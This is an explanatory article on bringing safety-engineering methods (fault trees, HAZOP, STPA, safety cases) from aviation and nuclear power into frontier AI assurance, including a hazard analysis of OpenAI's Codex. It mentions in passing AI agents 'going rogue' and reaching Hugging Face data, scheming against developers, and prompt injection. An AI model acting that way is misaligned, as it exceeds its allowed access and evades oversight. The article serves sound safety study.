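# Safety engineers from aviation, nuclear power and other high-hazard industries in frontier AI assurance

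## What safety engineers do in aviation and nuclear power

Safety engineers look for ways a system could cause harm, reduce those risks, and argue from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) date the field to about 1950 and trace it to the hazards of space flight and military projects. People usually cite aviation's safety record. In 2022, the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025).

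Some of these engineers now work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The companies that train these models (labs) and the government institutes that test them have also borrowed the engineers' methods for assurance, the work of producing and checking reasons to be confident that a system is safe. These methods are easiest to explain using a much simpler machine.

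### A pressure tank and its safeguards

*Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a NASA manual (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), uses a pressure tank as a teaching example. A pump fills the tank from a reservoir in 60 seconds. When the pressure reaches a threshold, a pressure switch opens and releases the pump relay, an electrically operated switch that then cuts power to the motor. A timer backs up the pressure switch by shutting the system down after 60 seconds of continuous pumping. An outlet valve drains the tank and the cycle starts again. The tank has no relief valve, which would open automatically if the pressure rose too high.

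Harm means injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm if conditions outside the system are unfavourable. An overfilled tank is a hazard, and whether it hurts anyone depends on who is nearby. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, so a rare reactor meltdown and a common car crash can both be serious risks. A safeguard is anything that makes harm less frequent or less severe, such as a pressure switch, a timer or a fence.

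Residual risk is the risk left after all safeguards are counted. It is never zero, so somebody has to decide whether it is tolerable. The National Academies committee treats that as a social judgement that engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to reach together, and that depends on the setting. The tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between airline and military service, and the Wright brothers accepted far more danger than a passenger would today.

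Engineers protect against a serious hazard with several layers of safeguards, so that each layer can make up for the failure of the one before. This is called defence in depth. *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, refers to five levels that are as independent of one another as is practicable. The first level prevents abnormal operation through good design. The next levels detect failures and keep faults within the limits the designers allowed for, and the levels after those deal with severe conditions that exceed the design. For the tank, the layers might be a thick wall, then the pressure switch and a relief valve, then a blast wall around the whole installation.

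Safeguards are hard to make independent of one another. If three relief valves each fail one time in a thousand and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion (0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001). But if one failure in a hundred comes from something the valves share, such as a manufacturing flaw that the inspectors missed, all three fail together about once in 100,000 (0.001 × 0.01), ten thousand times as often. This effect, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once, is common-cause failure. The figures are from Stamatelatos and colleagues.

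A fourth identical valve would hardly help, since it would probably have the same flaw. A device that works on a different principle might help, and engineers call this diversity. Software is a difficult case because two computers running the same program can fail in the same way at the same moment. McDermid and colleagues also describe what aircraft engineers call a particular risk, a single failure with far-reaching consequences. Their example is a burst engine, whose fragments can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines together.

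### The older methods of hazard analysis

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could reach a hazardous state. Engineers do one before the system operates and repeat it as the system changes. The older methods differ mainly in where the search begins.

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineer lists every component, writes down each way it can fail, and traces how each failure would affect the whole system. In a system that pumps fluid into a tank, for example, the pump relay can stick open, which isn't dangerous because the pump never starts and the tank stays empty. The relay's contacts can also weld shut, which is dangerous because the pump never stops. If the pressure switch sticks closed, a timer still stops the pump, so the engineer would mark that fault as non-critical.

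Stamatelatos and colleagues give an example with two amplifiers in which separating the modes like this lowers the estimated probability of system failure from 2 in 1,000 to 2 in 10,000, because only the fatal modes are counted instead of every amplifier fault. FMEA considers faults one at a time, so it misses combinations. Stamatelatos and colleagues also call the exercise "completely futile" when a team fills out forms instead of analysing the system.

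Fault tree analysis runs in the opposite direction. It begins with the accident, here a rupture of the tank after pumping has started. The analyst asks for the immediate cause, then for the cause of that, and stops at parts for which failure data exist. An OR gate joins causes any one of which is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must coincide. For the tank, the finished tree reduces to one line:

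rupture = wall fails OR pump relay sticks OR (pressure switch sticks AND (timer OR holding relay OR start switch sticks))

The holding relay keeps the system powered after the operator lets go of the start switch. A minimal cut set is a combination of faults that is enough to burst the tank, but would not be if any one of them were removed. The tank has five, ranked below using the handbook's assumed failure probabilities.

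| What has to fail | Chance per million | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Pump relay | 30 | 86% |
| Tank wall | 5 | 14% |
| Pressure switch and timer | 0.01 | under 0.1% |
| Pressure switch and holding relay | 0.003 | under 0.1% |
| Pressure switch and start switch | 0.003 | under 0.1% |

The total is about 35 in a million (the handbook prints 34). Most of it comes from one relay. The pressure switch and the timer both stop the pump through this relay, so neither safeguard works if its contacts weld shut. Students who do this exercise often miss the relay because they go straight from the rupture to the pressure switch.

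Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend adding a relief valve, which responds to the pressure itself, and removing the timer. If the new valve fails one time in a thousand, independently of the other parts, the same arithmetic gives a little over 5 in a million. Nearly all of that residual risk comes from the wall giving way at ordinary pressure, so more relief valves would barely reduce it.

Engineers have not always trusted such calculations. Early in the Apollo programme, one gave an unacceptably low probability of getting astronauts to the moon and back, and the result led NASA to avoid quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986. It relied instead on FMEA and other qualitative methods. The nuclear industry took up probabilistic assessment sooner, after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A fault tree also contains only the faults its author thought realistic,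 and no calculation can make up for the ones left out.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team takes each intended function of a plant, imagines departures from it, and asks what could cause them and what would follow. For example, if a pump should deliver fluid for up to 60 seconds, the team might consider the pump running for longer, the fluid flowing back into the reservoir, or the fluid arriving much hotter than planned. Some of these departures reveal no hazard. McDermid and colleagues describe the method as exploratory, and its advantage over a fault tree is that the team need not know in advance which accident it is looking for.

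### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, considers these tools out of date. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) says most of them are 50 to 70 years old and argues that HAZOP and fault trees rest on assumptions about accident causes that are no longer complete. Computers, in particular, have introduced accidents in which no component fails.

The tank can have this kind of accident. Suppose a computer replaces the relays, and its program runs the pump for 60 seconds whenever the outlet valve closes, because the programmer assumed that the tank would then be empty. One day an operator closes the valve while the tank is still half full. The tank bursts even though the pump and valve work and the program runs exactly as written, so there would be no failed part to list in an FMEA.

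Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis that looks for unsafe control actions rather than broken parts. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Tutorial*, Thomas (2013) describes accidents as "a control problem, not a failure problem". A controller, which may be a person or a program, acts on a process using a model of the process's state, and feedback keeps that model up to date. Accidents happen when the controller's command does not suit the actual state. Engineers prevent them by constraining behaviour, for example by allowing a pump to run only while the measured pressure is below a threshold. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the working procedure.

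The older methods are less limited than this contrast implies, since a fault tree can include human and software errors. But Stamatelatos and colleagues note that analysts generally leave out errors of commission, in which a person does something wrong rather than failing to do something right. Such errors are hard to bound and to assign probabilities to. STPA is meant to address a similar gap. Car engineers have a related idea, called "safety of the intended functionality", which covers cases where a vehicle operates as designed but meets a situation beyond its abilities.

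### The safety case

The analyses produce trees and tables, but someone still has to decide whether the tank may operate. Many industries base that decision on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) takes essentially this definition from a British defence standard. The definition includes the setting because the same machine can be safe in one place and dangerous in another. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it needs limits on the force it can apply to frail people, while in a factory the main precaution may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff come near.

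A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the tank will not rupture in normal use or after any single fault". The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For the tank, it might be that a rupture requires either a weak wall or excess pressure, and that inspection would reveal a weak wall and the relief valve would prevent excess pressure. The evidence would be the weld inspection records, the valve's test results and the fault tree. The Office for Nuclear Regulation advises that a key claim usually needs several kinds of evidence, and it expects the safety case to state the design's weaknesses openly.

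British law also requires the operator to show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The safety case covers the system from first design to retirement. At the design stage it consists largely of intentions and principles, but by the time the plant runs it must contain detailed evidence, the limits operators must keep to, and the maintenance the safety argument depends on.

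Habli and colleagues write that the British nuclear industry first adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the 1957 fire at Windscale. The legal basis was the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, under which nobody may install or operate a reactor on a site without a licence. The licence conditions now explicitly require a safety case. Other British industries followed after disasters: offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and most recently high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

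The style of regulation also changed. Under prescriptive regulation, the authority specifies the solution, such as the size of a relief valve, the pressure it is set to and a yearly test. An inspector can check compliance quickly, but the rule may suit older tanks better than newer ones. Under goal-setting regulation, the authority states the required result, for instance that the risk of rupture must be as low as reasonably practicable, and the operator has to work out how to achieve it and prove that it has. *Regulatory reform*, by the consultancy Risktec, gives the principle behind Britain's 1974 health and safety law as "those that create risk are best placed to manage it".

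In practice the two styles mix. The *Nuclear Site Licence Conditions* from the Health and Safety Executive, then the nuclear regulator, include some specific duties, but most of the conditions require the licensee to devise and carry out its own adequate arrangements. Under the current nuclear guide, designs are still expected to follow established engineering codes. It is hard to say how much the goal-setting approach has improved safety. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, acknowledge that industries have adopted them because they seem sensible, not because there is conclusive evidence that they work.

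### From written requirement to service

The safety case depends on an ordinary engineering routine that keeps the system identifiable from the first document to the last day of service. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the nuclear predecessor of the NASA manual, defines a system as "a deterministic entity comprising an interacting collection of discrete elements". Here "deterministic" means identifiable, and the handbook calls it futile to analyse something that nobody can clearly identify.

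Safety engineering starts with written requirements. Some describe what the customer wants, and others come from the hazard analysis, such as a requirement that the pump stop before the pressure reaches a stated limit. Engineers then trace each requirement to the part or the lines of code that fulfil it, and verify by test, inspection or calculation that the requirement holds. Textbooks draw this sequence as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and the matching tests coming up the other. An error that engineers catch while writing requirements costs far less to fix than one they find at the end. They also check more thoroughly where a failure could do more harm, so flight control software gets more checking than a cabin entertainment system.

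Once the design passes, the engineers freeze the configuration: they record the exact version they verified and allow no change without a new review. Vesely and colleagues explain that a changed system is a new system and needs its own analysis. A four-engine aircraft that has lost one engine, for example, is a different aircraft with different landing characteristics. British nuclear licence conditions also require a documented safety justification for a modification to an existing plant.

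The system then needs a regulator's approval. The developers do much of the analysis because they have access to the details of the design, and independent reviewers check it. The reviewers are more independent where the potential harm is greater. Once the system is in service, its operators report incidents, so a fault on one aircraft can lead to repairs on all the others of its type. According to McDermid and colleagues, the decision to deploy has historically received the closest scrutiny, and later updates less.

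A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written instructions. Suppose a camera now watches the tank's pressure gauge and a neural network decides when to stop the pump. Engineers collect photographs of the gauge, label each one "safe" or "too high", and run an algorithm that adjusts the network's numerical parameters, often millions or billions of them, until its answers closely match the labels. Language models are first trained with a variant of this procedure to predict the next word in a vast body of text. Further training then fits them to particular tasks.

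Three steps of the routine, writing requirements, tracing and verification, assume that someone wrote the behaviour down. Engineers can still require that the pump stop at the limit, but for the network's own task, recognising a high reading, the closest thing to a specification is the set of labelled photographs. Tracing needs an identifiable piece of the design for each requirement, and no particular parameter represents "needle in the red". Verification compares behaviour with a specification, and the National Academies committee finds that the established techniques for checking safety software are not generally compatible with technologies that are "not specification driven". Freezing does not depend on written behaviour, since engineers can lock a file of parameters like any other file. Approval and incident reporting do not depend on it either, although a regulator who signs an approval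 normally has the results of the first three steps.

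## Who has moved into frontier AI work

In a 2026 forum post, a practising systems safety engineer asked why the profession is not involved in work on the risks of advanced AI. The engineer has designed safety cases and attended police-led investigations of failure sites, and now works mainly on robots and other autonomous machines. The engineer also believes that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, and so has ties to both communities that the post criticises.

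Many safety engineers are criticised for underestimating the novelty of alignment (making an AI system pursue what its developers intend) and for assuming that existing frameworks will transfer cleanly. Many also refuse to accept AI as a risk at all. The author thinks AI safety researchers are right to doubt that the frameworks will transfer cleanly, but some of them also reject everything other industries have learned about assurance. The author held talks with some AI organisations and always met serious scepticism.

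The author thinks the two fields study much the same failures under different names. An engineer who specifies an autonomous vehicle has to ask what it would do if it took every instruction in the narrowest or most inconvenient way. AI researchers call this specification gaming, where a system meets its objective as written but defeats the purpose. The author suggests several possible reasons why the engineers are missing. Their methods may not scale to AI, they may have explained themselves badly, or "safety" in AI may still mean measuring what models can do.

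It is unclear how few safety engineers from other high-hazard industries work in frontier AI, because there is no public headcount of them at AI labs, government institutes or the firms that assess models from outside. The available evidence is a handful of careers, some job adverts and the author lists of papers. Safety engineering methods may have spread further than the engineers, since a lab can take a method from a handbook without hiring anyone who has used it.

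### Engineers who changed fields

Heidy Khlaaf's career is the best documented. She has a doctorate from University College London in formal verification, the mathematical proof that software meets its specification, according to her biography at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit. She has led safety audits of systems from drones to large nuclear plants, using standards such as IEC 61508 for safety-related electronics and DO-178C for aircraft software. She was a senior systems safety engineer at OpenAI from late 2020 to mid-2021, according to the AI Now Institute's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money*, and led the safety evaluation of Codex, a model that writes computer code.

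Khlaaf later directed AI assurance at Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, where she led the cyber evaluations for the launch of the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. She has been chief AI scientist at AI Now since 2024, according to the Oeko-Institut's *AI algorithms are unsuitable for safety-critical applications*. Her time inside a lab therefore lasted less than a year. AI Now credits her with a framework from that period that has become a de facto methodology across labs, though this is her employer's judgement.

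She now criticizes the companies. The AI Now Institute's *After OpenAI's Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash* (September 2026) quotes her arguing that AI companies could give outsiders access to their systems, because outsiders already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

Another engineer came from the oil industry. In December 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superhuman AI, published *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*. Its author used to work in reliability engineering and risk assessment at ExxonMobil. Reliability engineers manage the risk of equipment failure over the long term and share many concepts with safety engineers. The essay applies those concepts to frontier AI and concludes that a mature industry facing such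 a risk would halt operations.

Simon Mylius, a Chartered Engineer, worked for 13 years on the safety-critical parts of hydrogen and high-voltage vehicles. He gives this history in *Simon Mylius*, a profile on the site of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. In 2025 he applied STPA to frontier AI during a winter fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a policy research organisation. He now runs a database project on AI incidents at MIT, according to MIT FutureTech's *Simon Mylius*. He was also technical lead of an observatory, funded by the UK AI Security Institute, that looks for early signs of AI systems scheming against their users or developers. He writes that STPA, safety cases and incident investigation are "largely absent from frontier AI development".

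Two people at Stanford came from aerospace, as researchers rather than safety assessors. Duncan Eddy has a doctorate in aerospace engineering and is executive director of the Stanford Center for AI Safety, according to Stanford Mineral-X's *Duncan Eddy*. Mykel Kochenderfer worked on systems that warn pilots of nearby aircraft and recommend manoeuvres. In Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety*, he says aviation defines safety physically, as avoiding "metal hitting metal". He says the considerations are very different for a chatbot that should explain sparks but refuse to describe a bomb.

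Of these five, only Khlaaf is known to have worked at a frontier lab, and she left in 2021. The others work at universities or nonprofits.

Their published views fit the forum post's complaints poorly. MIRI's engineer thinks AI is extremely likely to cause extinction, and writes that traditional risk assessment mostly fails for the long-term effects of smarter-than-human AI. Mylius also takes existential risk seriously, and talks about adapting the old frameworks.

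Khlaaf's position is the hardest to classify. In remarks that the AI Now Institute collected in September 2026, she says scientific claims about AI killing everyone have to be falsifiable: "You need to be able to prove or disprove them." A safety engineer would ask the same of any claimed hazard, and asking for evidence does not amount to denying the risk. She is also confident in existing tools. After the 2026 hack in which OpenAI's agents reached data at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, she said ordinary security engineering would have stopped it much earlier.

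The five engineers who moved are a poor sample of the profession's views on AI, because an engineer who thinks AI is harmless has little reason to change jobs.

### What employers ask for

AI companies recruit traditional safety engineers mostly for robots, which can hit people, a hazard that existing engineering standards already cover. OpenAI's October 2026 advert for a *Lead Safety Engineer, Robotics* offers $381,000 to $423,000 a year plus equity. The engineer would lead hazard analyses and FMEAs, write safety cases and prepare evidence for future certification. OpenAI prefers candidates who know IEC 61508 or comparable standards, and lists aerospace among the useful backgrounds. Google DeepMind's April 2025 advert for a *Staff Robotics Systems Safety Engineer* describes similar duties and lists knowledge of STPA as a plus.

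For language models, the same companies mostly want machine-learning researchers. In June 2026, Google DeepMind advertised for two people to fill the role of *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment*. They would find new ways in which models could cause catastrophe and measure the risk before and after mitigations. A safety engineer would recognise much of this as hazard analysis and residual risk estimation. But Google DeepMind required extensive research experience with deep learning or large models, and did not list system safety among the desirable extras.

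This preference has a practical reason, which is that much of the job is designing experiments on models and writing them in Python, and a reactor safety specialist may never have done that. Google DeepMind also says that general ability to assess future risks matters more for the role than specialist knowledge. A safety engineer could therefore qualify, but only if they also have the research experience.

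Other openings follow the same pattern. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) requires three years in software development or machine learning. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety Training and Evaluations* (September 2026) is open to people with no previous work in safety, provided they are strong in fields such as machine-learning engineering or quantitative research. An OpenAI advert for a threat modeller, from November 2025, is a partial exception because it lists experience of risk analysis in security, national security or safety, along with a strong grasp of the alignment literature.

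In a July 2024 job posting, *Safety Case Specialist (Safety Mitigations)*, Anthropic said it intended to build an interdisciplinary team and expected to learn from aerospace, nuclear security and systems safety, among other fields. The specialist would write safety cases for models with dangerous capabilities and present the findings to the board, at a salary of $320,000 to $405,000. But Anthropic listed experience in systems safety or safety cases only as a bonus.

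Anthropic's advert *Safety Cases Manager, Responsible Scaling Team, London* contains the same passage about an interdisciplinary team. It then lists technical judgement, project management, leadership and commitment to AI safety as qualifications, but not experience in aerospace, nuclear work or systems safety. Anthropic may still have hired people with that experience, since an advert doesn't show who was hired.

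AI companies also use the words "safety" and "nuclear" for other kinds of work, which makes demand for these engineers look larger than it is. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 Anthropic openings in July 2026 for people to prevent catastrophic misuse, including an analyst for "Radiological & Nuclear Harms". That analyst would stop people from using AI to build weapons, which requires different knowledge from keeping a reactor safe. Anthropic's advert for a machine-learning infrastructure engineer gives fraud detection and content moderation as examples of "safety-critical domains". OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Safety Engineering* is for a team that builds the software that measures risk and enforces safeguards in the company's products.

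The UK AI Security Institute is somewhat more open to outsiders. Its job advert *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, with a deadline of 8 March 2026, invited applications from people who had produced threat models, risk analyses or safety cases in AI safety, cybersecurity, national security "or another domain". An aviation or nuclear engineer could meet that criterion, but would find it harder to meet the next, which is deep familiarity with either cybersecurity or the alignment literature. Pay ranged from £65,000 to £145,000, and even the top of that range is well below what OpenAI offers its robotics safety lead.

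These adverts are too few to measure the labour market. They lend some support to the forum author's suspicion that "safety" in AI means evaluating capabilities, because employers ask most consistently for the ability to run experiments on models. They also show that the labs know what a safety engineer does, since two labs describe the job accurately in adverts for work on robots.

### Training and outside roles

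The University of York hosts the clearest training route. Its doctoral centre in safe AI systems, SAINTS, brings AI researchers together with an established safety engineering group. Ibrahim Habli, whose work on safety cases appears in the previous section, belongs to both. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines the safety cases that AI researchers have written and calls for stronger collaboration between AI researchers and safety engineers. Feakins and Morgan also belong to the centre, and Morgan is from York's law school.

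In 2026 the University of York advertised a post, *Research Associate/Research Fellow in Safe AI Systems*, that includes joint projects with SAINTS students. The university asked for people who can extend safety science "rather than simply applying existing techniques", which is close to what the forum author wants from the profession.

Mid-career engineers have taken shorter routes. Mylius used a fellowship, and Khlaaf worked through a consultancy that assessed models for a government. Khlaaf also sits on the international standards committee for AI and belongs to a network of experts that supports the United Nations' AI advisory body, while the OECD lists Mylius in its expert group on AI incidents. These advisory roles give engineers a say in standards and in how governments record accidents, but seldom give them access to a model while a lab is still designing it, when a hazard analysis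 can change the most.

### Who writes the safety cases

Author lists give a rough measure of who is borrowing from high-hazard industries. Feakins and colleagues include an illustrative list of 13 documents on frontier AI safety cases in an appendix to their paper. Two have no named authors. They are companies' safety frameworks, the published policies on how a lab will identify and limit severe risks from its models. The table sorts the other 11 by publishing body, which Feakins and colleagues took from each paper's correspondence address or website.

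| Publishing body | Papers |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 3 |
| UK AI Security Institute with Redwood Research | 1 |
| UK AI Security Institute with independent authors | 1 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 2 |
| Apollo Research | 2 |
| Anthropic | 1 |
| Independent authors | 1 |

Redwood and Apollo are AI safety research organisations. None of the 11 papers comes from an aerospace or nuclear company, a safety regulator or a university safety-engineering group. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains how the method could work for AI companies and regulators, and all five authors were at GovAI.

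The 11 papers also come from a small group of 36 people, who share 57 author credits. Nine of the papers include at least one of five researchers: Marie Buhl, Joshua Clymer, Benjamin Hilton, Geoffrey Irving and Tomek Korbak.

Safety engineers have written more on the subject than the count in the table suggests. Affiliations show where people work, not what they trained in, so during his fellowship Mylius would have counted as a governance researcher despite his 13 years in engineering. The list also favours certain organisations, because Feakins and colleagues looked for work from the UK institute, Apollo, Redwood and the labs, or work that the *International AI Safety Report* cites. It omits *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which Mylius co-wrote, and the York group's own papers.

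Safety engineering methods have spread much further into frontier AI work than safety engineers have. Feakins and colleagues find that every paper on their list draws on the safety-critical literature in some form. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK institute made them a research agenda in 2024. When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, the duties included making sure that test results inform safety cases. The forum author's claim that AI safety makes no meaningful use of these methods is therefore too strong, unless "meaningful" requires using them as a safety engineer would, which Feakins and colleagues doubt that AI researchers do.

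David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *The Atlantic* that the AI industry must copy the layered safeguards of aviation and nuclear power. Hürriyet Daily News reported his argument in October 2026 in *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*.

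## Hazard analysis of OpenAI's Codex and of a coding agent

During her short time at OpenAI, Heidy Khlaaf led work on the hazards of Codex. OpenAI had made Codex by further training a language model on public code from GitHub, a site where programmers share software. A programmer typed a description or the first lines of a function, and Codex suggested code to complete it. Developers could use Codex through an API (a way for one program to send requests to another) or through Copilot, an assistant that OpenAI and GitHub built together.

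*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. Many of the findings had appeared a year earlier in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced Codex.

### Measuring Codex before rating its hazards

Khlaaf and her co-authors tested Codex's abilities before they assessed its risks, an order they concede may seem counter-intuitive. They did so because nobody knew what the model could do or how it would fail, whereas an engineer who analyses a pump starts with a rough knowledge of both.

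The researchers listed things that a competent programmer has to reason about and tested Codex on each. Codex could handle two or three interdependent variables but struggled with four or more. It could usually follow a short instruction, such as never dividing by zero. It failed every time at code in which several processes run at once and have to share data safely. It could not handle requirements for a whole system, such as an aircraft. A single word in the prompt often determined whether the answer was right, and a human expert had to interpret the results.

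These results helped Khlaaf and colleagues estimate how likely the hazards were. One hazard was that a malicious group would use Codex to build an aerospace or weapons system. They rated this improbable because the model could write only small, tightly specified pieces of code. AI researchers now call this an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because tests show it cannot do the harmful thing.

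The team adapted a US Department of Defense standard, MIL-STD-882E, for its ratings. It kept four levels of severity but widened their definitions, because a language model can cause harm without any physical action. "Critical" harm, for example, included manipulation, radicalisation and discrimination as well as injury. Errors counted only if they affected people's lives, so a wrong answer about whom a celebrity is dating did not qualify.

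The likelihood scale has five levels. Severity and likelihood together determine what the company should do:

| Severity | Frequent | Probable | Occasional | Remote | Improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Stop | Stop | Stop | Senior decision | Review |
| Critical | Stop | Stop | Senior decision | Senior decision | Review |
| Major | Stop | Senior decision | Senior decision | Review | Review |
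| Minor | Review | Review | Accept | Accept | Accept |

"Stop" means halting operations and fixing the problem at once. "Senior decision" means upper management chooses whether to accept the risk. "Review" means the risk is acceptable once management has reviewed it.

The paper works through three hazards as examples. In one, a programmer gives Codex code that contains a bug, and Codex adds more bugs. This can happen even when the model can write better code, because it is trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text. Chen and colleagues expected the problem to get worse as models grew. The hazard analysis rated it critical and probable, which means "stop". With code-checking tools, further training and better documentation, the rating fell to critical and occasional, which leaves the decision to senior management. Biased code, such as a program that assumes there are only two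 genders, got the same ratings before and after its controls.

The weapons hazard's rating changes from catastrophic and improbable to major and improbable after OpenAI limits the number of requests and the use of helper functions. But a limit on requests makes a weapon harder to build without making it less deadly, so the likelihood should have fallen and the severity stayed the same. The change also doesn't affect the decision, because both ratings call for a management review.

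Khlaaf and colleagues had too little data to calculate how often each harm would occur, so they used the verbal scale. They also write that the amount by which each control reduces risk is "still an open question". A change in rating from probable to occasional therefore reflects the team's judgement rather than a measured drop in failures.

### The wider list of hazards

Besides faulty code, the list of hazards includes unclear liability when Codex reproduces licensed software, the loss of programming jobs, the energy the model consumes and possible breaches of US export controls. Avoiding some hazards can worsen others. For example, barring users in certain countries could widen inequality between countries, while providing access carelessly could widen it within a country.

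Another hazard is that programmers come to trust Codex too much and stop checking its work. The team called this "falling asleep at the wheel" and proposed remedies such as highlighting the code Codex had written and adding short delays between suggestions to give programmers time to read them.

The team divided its proposed controls into those a company could adopt immediately, such as filters and limits on use, and those that needed research or long investment. The second group included removing certain software libraries from the training data and studying the effects on employment. Companies were to choose among the controls using the ALARP principle, weighing the safety benefit against the cost.

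Khlaaf later criticized this part of her own work in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), writing that the framework's sources of hazard, such as "application" and "system design", are too general for a systematic search. A HAZOP team can go through a plant function by function, but there is no obvious way to work through a category as broad as "application".

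Her remedy is to define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is supposed to work. Makers of self-driving cars already do this, for instance by limiting a car to motorways in clear weather. Analysts would then examine one use of a model at a time and record, for each hazard, who uses the system, where the fault enters and which groups it affects. In one example, a skin cancer classifier misses cancers on darker skin because its training images included too few patients with darker skin.

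This makes the search more orderly, but it requires a separate analysis for every intended use of a general-purpose model. It does not help with likelihood, which Khlaaf still calls an open problem. Engineers who design how a system learns do not decide what it learns.

### What OpenAI did with the analysis

OpenAI carried out the analysis for the Codex API and published its main findings, but there is little record of what happened next. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes how the company analyses risks before release, starts with few users, reviews how customers use its models and limits their requests. On the same day, OpenAI published a research agenda on how Codex might affect jobs. The framework recommends several of these measures, but OpenAI does not credit the framework for them, and it had been giving outside developers access to an earlier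 model, GPT-3, since June 2020. None of these documents records whether senior managers accepted the remaining risks or whether any rating delayed a release.

The same post has some evidence on how well OpenAI predicted misuse. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation from GPT-3 and malware from Codex. It then caught hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies, which had been less prominent in its early risk assessments. OpenAI had also capped the length of generated text to hinder disinformation, but a pilot study showed that the caps had little effect on policy violations.

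In 2021, Chen and colleagues concluded that Codex did not materially lower the barrier to writing malware. That judgement is also out of date. Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI believed a new Codex model, GPT-5.3-Codex, was its first that could meaningfully enable real-world cyber harm. OpenAI's safety framework now bars the release of a model rated "high" risk unless safeguards are in place.

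Codex has also changed into an agent that carries out programming tasks itself, and users can give it access to the internet. OpenAI warns that this access can lead to leaked passwords or to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The team based its 2022 ratings on a much weaker model, whose suggestions a programmer would accept or reject. It had expected the ratings to become outdated, and recommended testing Codex's abilities throughout the life of the product.

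### STPA on a release board

A hazard table also has the weakness of treating hazards one by one, though some come from the way parts of a system interact. Khlaaf therefore names STPA among the other methods that engineers need. STPA has four steps, which are easiest to follow on a small example.

Suppose a lab sells a recipe assistant, and a release board has to approve each new version before customers get it. The board has one control action, "approve release".

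In **step 1**, the analysts identify the losses that the people responsible for the system want to avoid, and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is that a customer has an allergic reaction. The hazard is that a version that omits allergy warnings is in service, which harms nobody until someone with an allergy uses that version to cook. The analysts then reverse the hazard to get a safety constraint: no version that omits the warnings may be in service, and if one is, the lab must notice and withdraw it.

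In step 2, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. The board gives orders to the release engineers, who install versions of the assistant. The board receives test reports and customer complaints as feedback, and uses them to form a picture of the assistant's condition, known in STPA as the board's process model.

Thomas (2024) gives an example of a wrong process model from NASA's Mars Polar Lander. The lander's legs vibrated as they unfolded, which produced a false touchdown signal, and the software switched off the engines. According to Leveson and Thomas, the lander was still 40 metres above the surface.

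**Step 3: unsafe control actions.** A control action can be unsafe in four ways.

| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The version in service omits allergy warnings, and the board fails to approve a corrected one |
| The controller gives it when it should not | The board approves a version that omits the warnings |
| The controller gives it too early, too late or out of order | The board approves a version before the allergy tests have finished |
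| The controller stops it too soon or applies it for too long | The board's approval never expires, and engineers still rely on it after changing the assistant |

**Step 4: causal scenarios.** The analysts then go round the control loop and ask how a version without warnings could end up in service, or stay there:

- The board reads an accurate report of the failure, but assumes that the engineers will fix it before launch.
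- The board reads a report on last week's version.
- The board rejects the version, but the release software installs every new version on Friday unless someone intervenes.
- The board orders a withdrawal and the engineers carry it out, but copies on customers' phones keep running.

Each scenario suggests a requirement. For example, every test report should identify the exact version tested, and the release software should do nothing without a recorded approval. Testing the model could reveal that a version omits allergy warnings, but not that the board was reading the wrong report.

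### Causes of losing control

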